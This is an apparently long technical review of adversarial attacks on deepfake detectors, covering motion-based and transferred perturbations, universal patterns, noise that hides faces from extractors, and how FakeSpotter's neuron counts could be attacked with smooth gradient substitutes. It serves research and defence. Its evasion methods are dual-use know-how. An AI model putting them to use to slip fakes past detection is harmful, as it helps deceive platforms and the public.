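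A detector that analyses motion might be harder to fool, because the attacker has to alter several frames consistently. Hussain and colleagues tested this on a network from the third-placed team in Facebook's challenge, which examines seven frames at a time. The network correctly classified 91.7% of unperturbed fake sequences. The ordinary white-box attack succeeded on every uncompressed sequence and 77.7% of compressed ones, while the averaged attack succeeded on every sequence in both formats. The query attacks did much worse after compression, succeeding on 24.4% of sequences without averaging and 51.0% with it.

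The white-box attacks needed larger perturbations here than against the single-frame detectors, about 9 steps for the ordinary attack and 15 for the averaged one. Motion may have given some protection, but this test also used different videos and a different network design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

### From one challenge entry to another

These attacks need either the detector's parameters or a very large number of queries. A platform can keep the parameters private, limit queries and withhold the detector's scores. Neekhara and colleagues therefore tested transferred attacks, which need no access to the target detector.

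Neekhara and colleagues attacked four single-frame detectors from the top three challenge entries, two of them from the second-placed team. The detectors were not very accurate, with an AUC of about 0.72 on the challenge's test set. The researchers took 100 fake and 100 real videos and tried to make the detectors misclassify each one. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one counted success per video and excluded videos that the detector had already misclassified.

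With full access, the ordinary attack succeeded on every video against all four detectors. Against a detector that the attacker hadn't used, its success rate ranged from 12% to 94%, with a mean of 38% across the twelve pairs of detectors. Averaging over transformations raised the mean to 61%. The table gives the averaged attack's results for each pair.

| Perturbation computed on | First place, EfficientNet-B7 | Second place, XceptionNet | Second place, EfficientNet-B3 | Third place, EfficientNet-B7 |
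|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place, EfficientNet-B7 | 100% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 89.0% |
| Second place, XceptionNet | 49.0% | 100% | 46.0% | 33.5% |
| Second place, EfficientNet-B3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 100% | 35.0% |
| Third place, EfficientNet-B7 | 99.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 100% |

Neekhara and colleagues give several reasons why perturbations fail to transfer between detectors. Detectors use different face trackers, which crop the face differently, and they resize and rescale the crop in different ways. Their training also uses different random alterations, which can leave some more robust than others. Averaging over shifts, resizing and noise makes a perturbation less dependent on these details, so it helps with transfer as well as compression.

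Transfer was strongest between the two detectors that used EfficientNet-B7, which suggests that a shared network design matters. Sharing a face tracker did not seem to be enough, since perturbations transferred less than half the time between the second-placed team's two detectors, which used the same tracker.

The choice of starting detector made a large difference. Perturbations computed on the third-placed detector worked best, and Neekhara and colleagues took this as a sign that it was the most robust of the four, since fooling it in the ordinary attack also required the largest changes. The size of the perturbations can't be the only explanation, because those computed on XceptionNet in the averaged attack were just as large but transferred much less well. The experiment can't establish how much each difference between the detectors contributed, because there were only four and they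 differed in several ways at once.

### One perturbation for many videos

Computing a separate perturbation for every frame takes time and expertise, so Neekhara and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker could add to the face in every frame of any video. They trained one pattern to make fake videos look real and another to make real videos look fake, using 100 videos for training and others for testing.

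The patterns succeeded on every test video against the detector used to compute them. Against the other detectors, the success rate ranged from 20% to 94.5% and averaged 68%. Patterns from the third-placed detector again transferred best, with at least 75% success against each of the others.

These more convenient patterns are also easier to see, as Neekhara and colleagues concede, because their budget was 40/255, well above the 16/255 for individual frames. They describe perturbations below about 25/255 as fairly imperceptible and still effective on several detectors, but report no test with viewers. Their main concern is that one expert could compute a pattern and share it with people who know nothing about adversarial attacks.

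*Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), a journal article, combines the two lines of work and makes clear that the transfer and universal results are for uncompressed video. The earlier experiments had tested compression on the detector under attack. Neither set measured how often a perturbation both survives compression and fools an unfamiliar detector, which is what someone uploading a fake to a social network would usually need.

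### Hiding the face from the extractor

Cao and Gong's random noise attacks the first stage of the pipeline, the face extractor, which in their tests was the open-source program Dlib. Unlike the perturbations above, the noise requires no gradient and no knowledge of the detector.

Cao and Gong took their frames from FaceForensics++ and Facebook's challenge. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, Dlib found no face in 62% of the challenge frames and about 10% of the FaceForensics++ frames. At 0.4, it found none in nearly all of the challenge frames and about 85% of the FaceForensics++ frames. Cao and Gong suspect that Dlib found more faces in FaceForensics++ because the dataset's creators had chosen videos with faces that were easy to extract. These figures may understate the problem, since any face region Dlib returned counted as a success, even if it was the wrong one.

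Cao and Gong's claim that people can hardly notice the noise even at a standard deviation of 0.4 is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper they scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. If the noise used the same scale, a standard deviation of 0.4 would be about 51 steps out of 255, which would normally look like heavy grain. Hussain and colleagues never allowed a change of more than 16 steps.

The test also used single frames, while in a video the detector can look for the face in many frames. If Dlib missed the face in 62% of frames and each failure were independent, it would miss the face in all ten sampled frames only about 1% of the time. With a miss rate of 85%, that rises to about 20%. Failures within one video probably tend to occur together, so the true figures could be higher, but an attacker would still need strong noise to hide a face reliably.

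An operator also has to decide what to do when the extractor finds no face. A system that lets such videos through is easy to evade this way, while one that sends them to a human reviewer is not, at least if a face is plainly visible. The operator could also try a second extractor. The challenge entries in Neekhara and colleagues' tests used three face trackers, none of them Dlib, and Cao and Gong didn't test whether the same noise would defeat these trackers.

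### What secrecy protects against

Keeping a detector's parameters private prevents the strongest attacks. Neekhara and colleagues fooled every detector on every video when they had full access, but their best method without it succeeded 61% of the time on average. Success could be as low as 33.5%, depending on which detector the attacker started from. Limiting queries also makes it harder for attackers to check whether a perturbation works before they publish the video.

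But this is weak protection against an attacker who needs only one video to get through. The attacker's chances also depend on which detectors are public, and the platform can't control that. The four challenge detectors were all trained on the same collection of videos, so they may have shared more weaknesses than a public detector and a private one would. Even so, later evidence from images suggests that keeping a detector secret is still weak protection. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found low average transfer but much higher success for an attacker who can pick the best of many sources.

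Keeping a detector secret also doesn't help it catch fakes it has never learned to recognise. Even a classifier that Cao and Gong trained on three manipulation methods caught only 2% of the fakes made with a fourth, FaceSwap. Someone with a new manipulation method may not need to know anything about the detector to evade it.

### Later video detectors

More recent detectors rely more on motion, but ordinary compression can still weaken them. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) describes a detector that analyses how each pixel changes over time. It withstood blur, resizing and light compression, but its performance dropped sharply under the heaviest compression, which distorted the timing information it used. The detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) kept an average AUC above 0.92 under moderate H.264 compression. These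 results don't show how either detector would perform against calculated perturbations.

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing detectors that analyse motion in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*. Under heavy compression, the detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.75. Compression can therefore hurt the defender by destroying the evidence that a detector relies on, although it can also weaken an attacker's perturbation.

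Gu and colleagues also found a weakness specific to motion. The brightness of a small patch of the face varies from frame to frame, forming a signal that can be described as a sum of slow and fast waves. The researchers changed the strength of some waves but kept their timing. Weakening a narrow band of frequencies lowered the AUC by up to 41% on FaceForensics++.

They then tried four such alterations, with randomly chosen settings, on six other sets of videos. The detector that had done best on unaltered videos fell from an average AUC of 0.92 to between 0.61 and 0.70. None of the alterations used the detector's parameters or scores, so keeping these secret would not have prevented them.

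As a defence, Gu and colleagues trained a new detector, SpInShield, alongside a second network that searched for the most damaging changes to the strength of the waves. SpInShield's average AUC was 0.93 on unaltered videos and between 0.87 and 0.90 under the four random alterations, about 0.21 above the best existing detector on average.

An adaptive white-box attack, which optimised the alteration for each video to defeat the detector, reduced SpInShield's average AUC to 0.66, against 0.59 for the best existing detector in that test. SpInShield still performed better, but its lead was only about a third as large.

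## How FakeSpotter finds fake faces by counting active neurons

The detectors attacked in the experiments above all learned directly from real and fake examples, but FakeSpotter relies mainly on a network trained to recognise people. It passes a face through this network, counts the active neurons in each layer, and gives the counts to a small classifier that labels the face as real or fake. Wang and colleagues presented FakeSpotter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, after releasing a first version of the paper in 2019. They describe it as the first fake detector based on neuron coverage.

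### Why use a face recognition network?

A face recognition network is a surprising choice, because face swaps fool such networks easily. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, tested two well-known ones, VGG and Facenet, on videos of swapped faces. Each system stored the average output of a late layer for each enrolled person, and accepted a new face as that person if the layer's output was close enough to the average. Both systems were about 99% accurate on a standard set of genuine photographs, but VGG accepted 85.6% of the high-quality face swaps and Facenet 95.0%.

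Wang and colleagues cite this weakness but expect the activations inside the network to be more informative than its final answer. They reason that a network which recognises faces well must have learned to represent them in fine detail, and that each layer represents something different. The active neurons in each layer might therefore preserve subtle differences between real and fake faces. They also cite earlier work that used active neurons to detect adversarial examples.

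Looking at every layer is plausibly better than looking at just the last, because the last layers mainly represent identity and tend to discard everything else, which could include slightly unnatural skin texture. Earlier layers respond to edges and colours, so they should be less likely to discard it. Korshunov and Marcel's results fit this account, since both of their systems compared faces using late layers. But the results don't show that late layers contain no trace of a fake, because a system that only checks whether two faces belong to the same person would ignore such a trace even if it were there.

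Wang and colleagues call their idea a conjecture, and the 2019 version of their paper gives little direct evidence for it. In that version, they plot the number of active neurons in each layer for four fake faces and note that the plots look similar, but they include no real faces for comparison. They also don't test whether counts from all layers work better than counts from the last layer alone. The main evidence for the idea is therefore the finished detector's performance.

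### The threshold and the count

Unlike DeepXplore, FakeSpotter has a separate activation threshold for each layer. It calculates these thresholds from its training images, which include both real and fake faces. In the formula below, δ(n, x) is the output of neuron n for image x, |N| is the number of neurons in layer l, and |T| is the number of training images:

threshold of layer l = (sum of δ(n, x) over all neurons in the layer and all training images) / (|N| × |T|).

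The threshold is simply the layer's average output. Mean neuron coverage, or MNC, is the number of neurons that exceed it:

MNC(l, x) = the number of neurons n in layer l for which δ(n, x) > threshold of layer l.

MNC is a count, not a fraction, despite its name. It describes a single image, whereas coverage in DeepXplore describes a whole set of test inputs.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and there are only two training images, A and B. The neurons output 0, 2, 5 and 1 for image A, and 1, 0, 4 and 3 for image B. The eight outputs add up to 16, so the threshold, which is their average, is 2. Only the third neuron exceeds the threshold for image A, since the second neuron's output equals it, so the count for A is 1. The third and fourth neurons exceed it for image B, so the count for B is 2.

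The threshold stays at 2 when the detector later receives two new images, C and D:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neurons above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Images A and C activate different neurons but have the same count, as do images B and D. The classifier receives only the counts, so it can't use this layer to distinguish A from C or B from D. The counts also don't show how far each neuron exceeded the threshold.

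Counting active neurons discards information that can matter, as DeepXplore showed with a digit-reading network. But a fake detector doesn't need to identify the person. If fakes tend to activate more or fewer neurons than real faces in some layers, the counts may be enough to tell them apart.

The average is also sensitive to neurons with very large outputs. If the third neuron had output 21 instead of 5 for image A, the threshold would have risen from 2 to 4, and the count for image B would have fallen from 2 to 0 even though image B had not changed. One unusual image has little effect among thousands, but a neuron that consistently produces large outputs can keep the threshold so high that most neurons in its layer don't count as active.

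### From counts to a verdict

The 2020 version of FakeSpotter uses VGG-Face, a face recognition network, with the ResNet-50 design. It counts the active neurons in each convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and in each fully connected layer, which combines all the outputs of the layer before. ResNet-50 has about fifty such layers, so FakeSpotter reduces each face to about fifty numbers.

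For each generator, Wang and colleagues trained FakeSpotter on 5,000 real and 5,000 fake faces. They used these images first to calculate the thresholds and then to train the classifier, a small neural network with five layers. The face recognition network was already trained, and they left it unchanged.

A classifier with so few inputs can be small, which probably helps it learn from a modest number of examples. Getting the counts still requires a full pass through the face recognition network. In the 2019 version, Wang and colleagues complained that recording neuron outputs took too long, especially with FaceNet, which by their count had 163,000 neurons.

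The step-by-step listing in the 2019 version also can't be followed literally. It calculates one set of thresholds from fake faces and another from real faces, then applies each set to the kind of face it came from. This can't be done with a new image, because choosing a threshold would require already knowing whether the face was fake. The formula in the same version uses a single threshold for both kinds of face, as does the 2020 listing.

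### Results for different kinds of fake

In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested the method with three face recognition networks and a simple linear classifier. The fakes came from two generators, PGGAN (called ProGAN above) and StyleGAN. FakeSpotter was 78.2% accurate with VGG-Face, 80.5% with OpenFace and 84.8% with FaceNet. Three conventional networks that learned directly from the images were less accurate, at 58.9% to 70.1%.

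But this comparison favoured FakeSpotter. The conventional networks were tested on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake faces, while FakeSpotter was tested on 1,000 real faces and only 500 fakes. A detector that called every face real would be 50% accurate on the first set and 67% accurate on the second. The conventional networks may also have done poorly because they had only 9,000 training images. The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked, a network of the same type, did far better after training on 720,000.

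The 2020 version used newer fakes of four kinds: entirely synthetic faces, faces with edited attributes such as hair or glasses, faces with altered expressions, and face swaps. Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of more than 90% across the four. The results below for synthetic faces and three public video collections vary widely.

| Source of the fakes | Kind of fake | FakeSpotter's result |
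|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | Entirely synthetic faces | 98.6% accuracy |
| StyleGAN2 | Entirely synthetic faces | 91.8% accuracy |
| FaceForensics++ | Manipulated faces from videos | 98.5% accuracy |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | Manipulated faces from videos | 68.2% accuracy |
| Celeb-DF v2 | Face swaps from videos | AUC of 0.668 |

FakeSpotter made almost six times as many errors on StyleGAN2 as on PGGAN, the older generator. Two generators are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this result if the neuron counts depend on flaws that better generators remove.

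The result on Facebook's challenge is much weaker than one would expect from the average. The paper also reports an F1 score of 70.5% for it. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged faces that are fake, and recall, the share of fakes that the detector flags. If half of the test faces were fake, a detector that flagged every face would have an F1 score of 66.7%, so FakeSpotter's score is only slightly better.

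Other detectors struggled with these videos too. The leading challenge entries that Neekhara and colleagues attacked had an AUC of about 0.72 on the challenge's test set. FakeSpotter's low score may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the videos as to counting neurons. Its AUC on Celeb-DF v2 means that it rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real face only about two times in three.

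The high scores also don't show whether FakeSpotter can detect fakes from a generator outside its training data. It was trained on thousands of fakes from each generator, including PGGAN and StyleGAN2. Cao and Gong's detectors failed on deepfake methods that weren't in their training data, and a classifier trained on neuron counts could have the same problem.

The paper mainly compares FakeSpotter with AutoGAN, an earlier detector that detects traces left when a GAN enlarges a small image. FakeSpotter did better overall, so neuron counts can compete with a detector designed around one known flaw of GANs. The comparison doesn't show how FakeSpotter performs against the strongest detectors of the time, or how much of its advantage comes from the face recognition network. Measuring the network's contribution would require the same counts from a network trained on something other than faces.

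### What the reported AUC measures

An AUC normally describes a detector's performance at every possible threshold, but FakeSpotter's AUC figures seem to describe only one. In all eight rows of the main results table, including those for AutoGAN, the AUC matches this formula to within rounding:

AUC = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2.

The false negative rate is the share of fakes that the detector misses. The formula above gives the AUC of a detector that answers only "real" or "fake". Its two error rates give a single point on the ROC curve, and straight lines join that point to the curve's ends at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is (1 + T − F)/2, where T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. Replacing T with 1 minus the false negative rate gives the formula above.

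A detector's scores can give a very different AUC from its yes-or-no answers. Suppose a detector scores two fakes at 0.9 and 0.4 and two real photographs at 0.3 and 0.1, and flags anything above 0.5. Both fakes score higher than both real photographs, so the AUC calculated from the scores is 1. But the detector flags only one of the fakes and neither real photograph, so the AUC calculated from its yes-or-no answers is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

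The match in all eight rows suggests, but doesn't prove, that Wang and colleagues calculated AUC from yes-or-no answers. If they did, each figure is the average of the accuracy on real faces and the accuracy on fakes. The figures would probably understate what FakeSpotter could achieve with a better threshold, and it would be unfair to compare them with AUCs that other researchers calculated from scores. The same may be true of the 0.668 on Celeb-DF v2.

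The table's two error columns may also be the wrong way round, because the one labelled as the false positive rate equals 1 minus the recall, which is the definition of the false negative rate. A swap wouldn't affect the formula, which adds the two rates, but it would matter to an operator who wants to know how often FakeSpotter flags genuine faces.

### The same idea applied to voices

*DeepSonar* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to synthetic speech. It replaced the face recognition network with a speaker recognition network, which learns to identify who is speaking. A five-layer classifier again labels each recording real or fake, this time using one of two summaries of the activations.

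The first summary is the same count as MNC under another name. The second records the five largest outputs in each layer, so it preserves how strongly the most active neurons responded. Neither summary records which neurons produced the outputs.

DeepSonar's three test collections cover different languages and synthesis methods. FoR contains about 27,000 real and 27,000 fake English recordings, and the fakes come from seven text-to-speech systems, some of them commercial. Sprocket-VC contains English recordings in which software has converted one speaker's voice into another's. MC-TTS contains Mandarin speech, with fakes from Baidu's text-to-speech system. The table compares the accuracy of the two summaries.

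| Collection | Active-neuron counts | Five largest outputs per layer |
|---|---|---|
| FoR | 89.27% | 99.98% |
| Sprocket-VC | 99.89% | 100% |
| MC-TTS | 99.75% | 100% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 98.1% is the average of these six figures. The average for counts alone is 96.3%. On FoR, which Wang and colleagues consider the most challenging collection, the detector misclassified about one recording in nine when it used counts and about one in 5,000 when it used the five largest outputs.

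This is useful evidence about FakeSpotter because the two summaries come from the same network and differ only in the information they keep. For these voices at least, the strength of the largest activations carried information that the counts discarded. Finding out whether the same is true for faces would require a separate test.

DeepSonar also did much better than an earlier method that looks for unusual relationships between the frequencies in a recording. That method was 71.3% accurate on FoR and less accurate on the other two collections. The AUC figures again match the formula for yes-or-no answers. On FoR, for example, the counts had a false positive rate of 0.1193 and a false negative rate of 0.0946, which gives the reported AUC of 0.893.

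The perfect scores on the other two collections call for some caution. In MC-TTS, the real voices came from recorded lectures, while the fakes were readings of ancient Chinese poetry. The classifier might have learned to recognise the sound of a lecture recording, or a difference in speaking style, instead of signs of synthesis. This would resemble the JPEG shortcut that Carlini and Farid suspected in the image detector they attacked. A fairer test would use the same texts and similar recording conditions for real and fake voices.

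Some ordinary changes to a recording weakened DeepSonar, even when it used the better of its two summaries. Resampling had no noticeable effect, and changing the speed reduced the AUC by less than 5% on average. Adding footsteps reduced the AUC by nearly 20%, and adding wind or rain reduced it by nearly 25%. Wang and colleagues call these changes "manipulation attacks", but none is calculated to fool the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could include the neurons' behaviour in the objective when computing an adversarial voice, though they expect this to make the attack harder.

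### Fakes from diffusion models

The generators in FakeSpotter's tests date from 2020 or earlier. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) compares collections of fake images and lists FakeSpotter's as containing GAN faces but no diffusion images. It also lists the collection as not public, which makes the original experiments harder to repeat. *DiffusionFace* (2024) tested ten detectors on faces made with diffusion models, but FakeSpotter was not among them. There appears to be no published test of FakeSpotter on such faces.

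The closest evidence comes from *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026), which studied a network trained to recognise scenes such as bathrooms and city streets. The study compared 793 real photographs with two sets of fakes that showed similar content. One version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion made the first set from a written list of the objects in each photograph. A different version made the second set from both the list and the photograph itself.

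The researchers then examined the network's last hidden layer, which had 64 neurons. They counted a neuron as active if its output reached 80% of its own maximum across the real images. This is a stricter test than MNC's, which only requires an output above the layer's average.

The real image and its fake often had the same number of active neurons. For fakes made from text alone, the numbers differed in 402 of the 793 pairs, and the real image had more active neurons in 60.0% of those. For fakes based on the photograph, the numbers differed in 348 pairs, and the real image had more in 68.1%. According to statistical tests, differences this consistent would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

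A difference that is reliable on average can be of little use for judging a single image. Suppose someone sees the two counts for each pair and picks the image with fewer active neurons as the fake, guessing at random when the counts are equal. They would be right about 55% of the time with the first set of fakes and 58% with the second. A real detector would have a harder task because it wouldn't have the matching photograph to compare.

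FakeSpotter could do better than this because it combines counts from about fifty layers and trains a classifier on them, whereas Sen Sarma and colleagues looked at only one layer and didn't build a detector. They also report similar differences, varying in strength, with another network, another set of photographs and FLUX, a newer image generator.

Some of their other results are much weaker than they look. In one test, they selected the neurons that each real image had strongly activated and checked whether the fake activated the same ones. In every pair where the counts differed, the real image had more. The selection guaranteed this, because the real image activated all of the selected neurons and the fake could only match it or fall short. A second real photograph of a similar scene would probably fall short too, so the test would need such photographs as a control.

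Sen Sarma and colleagues also checked whether poorer image quality could explain the differences. Medium JPEG compression of the real photographs didn't reproduce the difference in counts, and mild blur didn't fully reproduce the overall pattern. Stronger blur changed the activations more, and the researchers still think image quality may be part of the explanation. If face recognition networks respond the same way, a detector that relies on neuron counts could mistake a blurred photograph for a fake.

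## What FakeSpotter's robustness tests cover and what they leave untested

Blur can change the activations in a scene recognition network, so it could also affect FakeSpotter. Wang and colleagues tested FakeSpotter on blur, compression, resizing and random noise, each at five strengths and on all four kinds of fake. The AUC fell by less than 3.77% on average. The average AUC on unprocessed images was 0.906, so it would have stayed at about 0.87 after processing.

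The AUC varied most for FaceForensics++ and for expressions altered with StyleGAN. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe artefacts in FaceForensics++ and strong changes of expression in the StyleGAN images.

This result is useful because many images undergo some of this processing before they reach a platform. But the blur test was milder than its settings suggest. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues raised the standard deviation, which controls how evenly the weights are spread, but kept the neighbourhood at 3 by 3 pixels. The central pixel has about 20% of the weight at a standard deviation of 1 and about 12% at 3. Its weight can't fall below a ninth, or 11%, so higher settings add almost no blur.

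The average could also hide a shift from one kind of error to the other. FakeSpotter's main AUC figures seem to come from yes-or-no answers. If the robustness figures do too, a detector's AUC would fall by only 0.035 if it missed 16 more of every 100 fakes but wrongly flagged 9 fewer of every 100 real faces.

DeepSonar, the version for voices, was tested more widely, and its performance fell further. Wang and colleagues applied 15 changes to 500 real and 500 fake recordings from FoR, the hardest of their three collections. Fireworks and passing trains reduced the AUC by up to 18% on average, and wind and rain by nearly 25%. Shifting the pitch by up to four semitones reduced it by less than 15%, and the larger shifts made the words too hard to understand to be of much use to a forger.

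DeepSonar may tolerate louder background noise than its reported figures imply. Wang and colleagues report good detection, even in wind, as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was above 35. Their formula squares the amplitudes first, which doubles the usual decibel figure, so noise at 35 has about 13% of the voice's amplitude, compared with about 2% on the usual scale.

All of these voice tests used the five largest outputs in each layer, whereas FakeSpotter uses counts of active neurons. The tests therefore don't show how well those counts would withstand the same noise.

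### Perturbation attacks with no attacker

The FakeSpotter paper uses "perturbation attacks" both for this ordinary processing and in its criticism of other detectors. Wang and colleagues write that neural networks trained to tell real images from fake ones are vulnerable to perturbation attacks such as imperceptible noise, citing Goodfellow and colleagues' work on FGSM. But they test their own detector with random noise, which is a far weaker test than FGSM.

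Wang and colleagues also argue that neuron behaviour is a safer input for a classifier than raw pixels, because attackers can easily perturb pixels. But the activations depend on the pixels, so an attacker who changes the image can change the counts too. It would take an experiment to find out whether small changes to the image can move the counts far enough to mislead the classifier, and tests that use only ordinary image processing can't show this.

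The FakeSpotter paper concedes in its discussion that an attacker could evade the detector by adding adversarial noise, though the attacker would have to trade off success against keeping the changes invisible.

### Why a simple gradient attack would stall

An attacker who wants FakeSpotter to accept a fake has to change only one decision. Pixel values determine the activations, the activations determine the counts, and the counts determine the classifier's score. To find out how a pixel affects the score, backpropagation multiplies the rates of change along this chain and adds up the results for all the neurons:

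effect of a pixel on the score = sum of (effect of the count on the score) × (effect of the activation on the count) × (effect of the pixel on the activation).

The middle factor is the problem because MNC, FakeSpotter's count of active neurons, changes only when a neuron's output crosses its layer's threshold. If the threshold is 2, for example, raising an output from 1.9 to 1.99 leaves the count unchanged, while raising it to 2.01 adds one. The count's rate of change, and therefore the whole product, is zero at every output except the threshold itself, where the count jumps and its rate of change is undefined.

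When the gradient is zero, FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged. A random starting point doesn't help, since the gradient is almost certainly zero there too. Withstanding a standard PGD attack therefore wouldn't show that FakeSpotter is robust. The attack would fail because the gradient contains no information about nearby thresholds, and the counts might still be easy to change.

### How attackers get past step functions

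An attacker can restore the missing information by replacing each step with a smooth curve of similar shape, such as one that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at the threshold. For the neuron above, the curve might give 0.27 at an output of 1.9, 0.48 at 1.99 and 0.52 at 2.01. Because the curve slopes at 1.9, the gradient now shows that raising this neuron's output would help raise the count. The curve is nearly flat for a neuron far below the threshold, so the attack concentrates on neurons close to switching.

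In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed this into a general method. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged to get its real output, and uses the smooth substitute only to calculate the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually points in a useful direction.

Athalye and colleagues tried their method on thermometer encoding, a defence that uses the same kind of threshold step as FakeSpotter. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which levels the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers knew that ordinary gradients would not work, so they devised a special attack for their own tests. Under that attack, a network with the encoding was still 50% accurate on a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues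 used smooth substitutes for the threshold steps and reduced its accuracy to 0% with the same limit on pixel changes, and to 1% with half that limit.

The designers also combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 50% that a network reached with adversarial training alone. The designers had generated the training examples with their own weaker attack, so the network had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

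Earlier results had suggested that the designers' white-box attack was weak. It left the combined defence's accuracy at 80%, while perturbations transferred from another network had reduced it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so if a white-box attack does worse, the attacker probably isn't using the extra access well. The same comparison would be a useful check on any future test of FakeSpotter.

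Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden or unusable gradients. Their attacks completely broke six of the seven. Only 45% of attacks succeeded against the other, which uses an image generator to clean up its input. Hidden gradients therefore tend to give poor protection, but the first adaptive attack on a new system may not succeed every time.

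FakeSpotter's steps should be fairly easy to replace with smooth substitutes. Each of its fifty or so layers passes its ordinary outputs to the next, and the counts go only to the final classifier. The path from any one neuron to the score therefore crosses a single step, so errors from the substitutes shouldn't accumulate from layer to layer. The more accurate of DeepSonar's two summaries uses the five largest outputs, which are ordinary activations, so it gives an attacker a usable gradient directly.

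Hussain and colleagues' query attacks don't need gradients, so they might work even though FakeSpotter's neuron counts stay flat until a neuron crosses its threshold. Their noise patterns could push some neurons across. The attacker would still have to see FakeSpotter's scores and make many queries. An attacker could also compute a perturbation on an ordinary detector and try it on FakeSpotter, but there is no evidence on how well this would work against neuron counts.

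### The case for the defence

FakeSpotter may be hard to fool because an attacker has to make the counts of activated neurons in many layers look natural at once. A change that brings one layer's count closer to that of a real face may push another's further away, and the attacker can't adjust the layers separately because each takes its input from the one before. A classifier that has learned which combinations of counts are typical of real faces could detect a mismatch.

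This should make the attack harder than moving a single count, but the attacker can aim for any combination of counts that the classifier accepts as real, even one that no real face produces. The classifier learned from ordinary real faces and ordinary fakes, so it wasn't trained to reject unusual combinations that neither group produces. The attacker can also adjust 150,528 pixel values in a 224-by-224 image to steer only about fifty counts. Since the counts don't record which neurons are active, many different patterns of activation would work equally well. Making all layers look natural is therefore less demanding than it first appears, though this doesn't prove that a perturbation small enough to be invisible exists for every fake.

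The trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe is real, but it applies to almost any detector. Larger changes to an image make an attack more effective but also easier to see. A detector's robustness depends on how large a change the attacker needs. The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked was subject to the same trade-off, yet changing each pixel value by one step reduced its AUC to almost zero. Wang and colleagues don't measure how large a change is needed to evade FakeSpotter, so their claim doesn't show whether it is hard to evade.

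*DLA* (2019) offers the defence some indirect support. It reports that adversarial examples leave a characteristic pattern in neuron coverage, and that a detector can recognise this pattern even for attack methods it was not trained on. If that holds for face recognition networks, perturbing a fake could noticeably change its neuron counts. But FakeSpotter's classifier was not trained to recognise such changes, and an adaptive attacker would optimise the counts directly and could try to avoid producing the pattern.

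### The dispute over neuron coverage

Software testing researchers disagree about whether neuron coverage measures anything well. After Pei and colleagues proposed it, other tools also used it to guide the search for new test inputs, on the implicit assumption that higher coverage means better tests.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questioned structural coverage measures early on. Its preliminary study found adversarial examples throughout the space of activation patterns that these measures define, while natural images were sparse there. It concluded that coverage-guided tools probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little.

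Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger test. They modified two attacks, PGD and one by Carlini and Wagner, by adding a penalty for uneven activations within a layer. The penalty is high when a few neurons respond strongly and the others barely respond, so reducing it tends to activate inactive neurons. They varied the penalty's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of 100 images each. The eight networks in the study classified digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles for a car.

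They then checked whether sets with higher coverage were better on three criteria: how many images fooled the network, how natural the images looked by two automatic measures, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread across classes. For each criterion, they computed 64 correlations with coverage, using different combinations of network, attack, activation threshold and, for naturalness, measure.

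| Criterion | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Coverage can rise without improving a test. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them with an attack that raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as eights, which tend to activate many neurons anyway. The attack had raised coverage mainly by making other digits resemble eights.

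They also question whether individual neurons are the right thing to count. A measure that treats each neuron separately doesn't capture how neurons in a layer work together, or that one neuron may respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

Their results call for caution because the penalty competes with the attack's main aim, so a heavier penalty could reduce the number of successful attacks whether or not coverage itself matters. Many of the individual correlations were also statistically insignificant. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they claim only that coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, not that it is useless.

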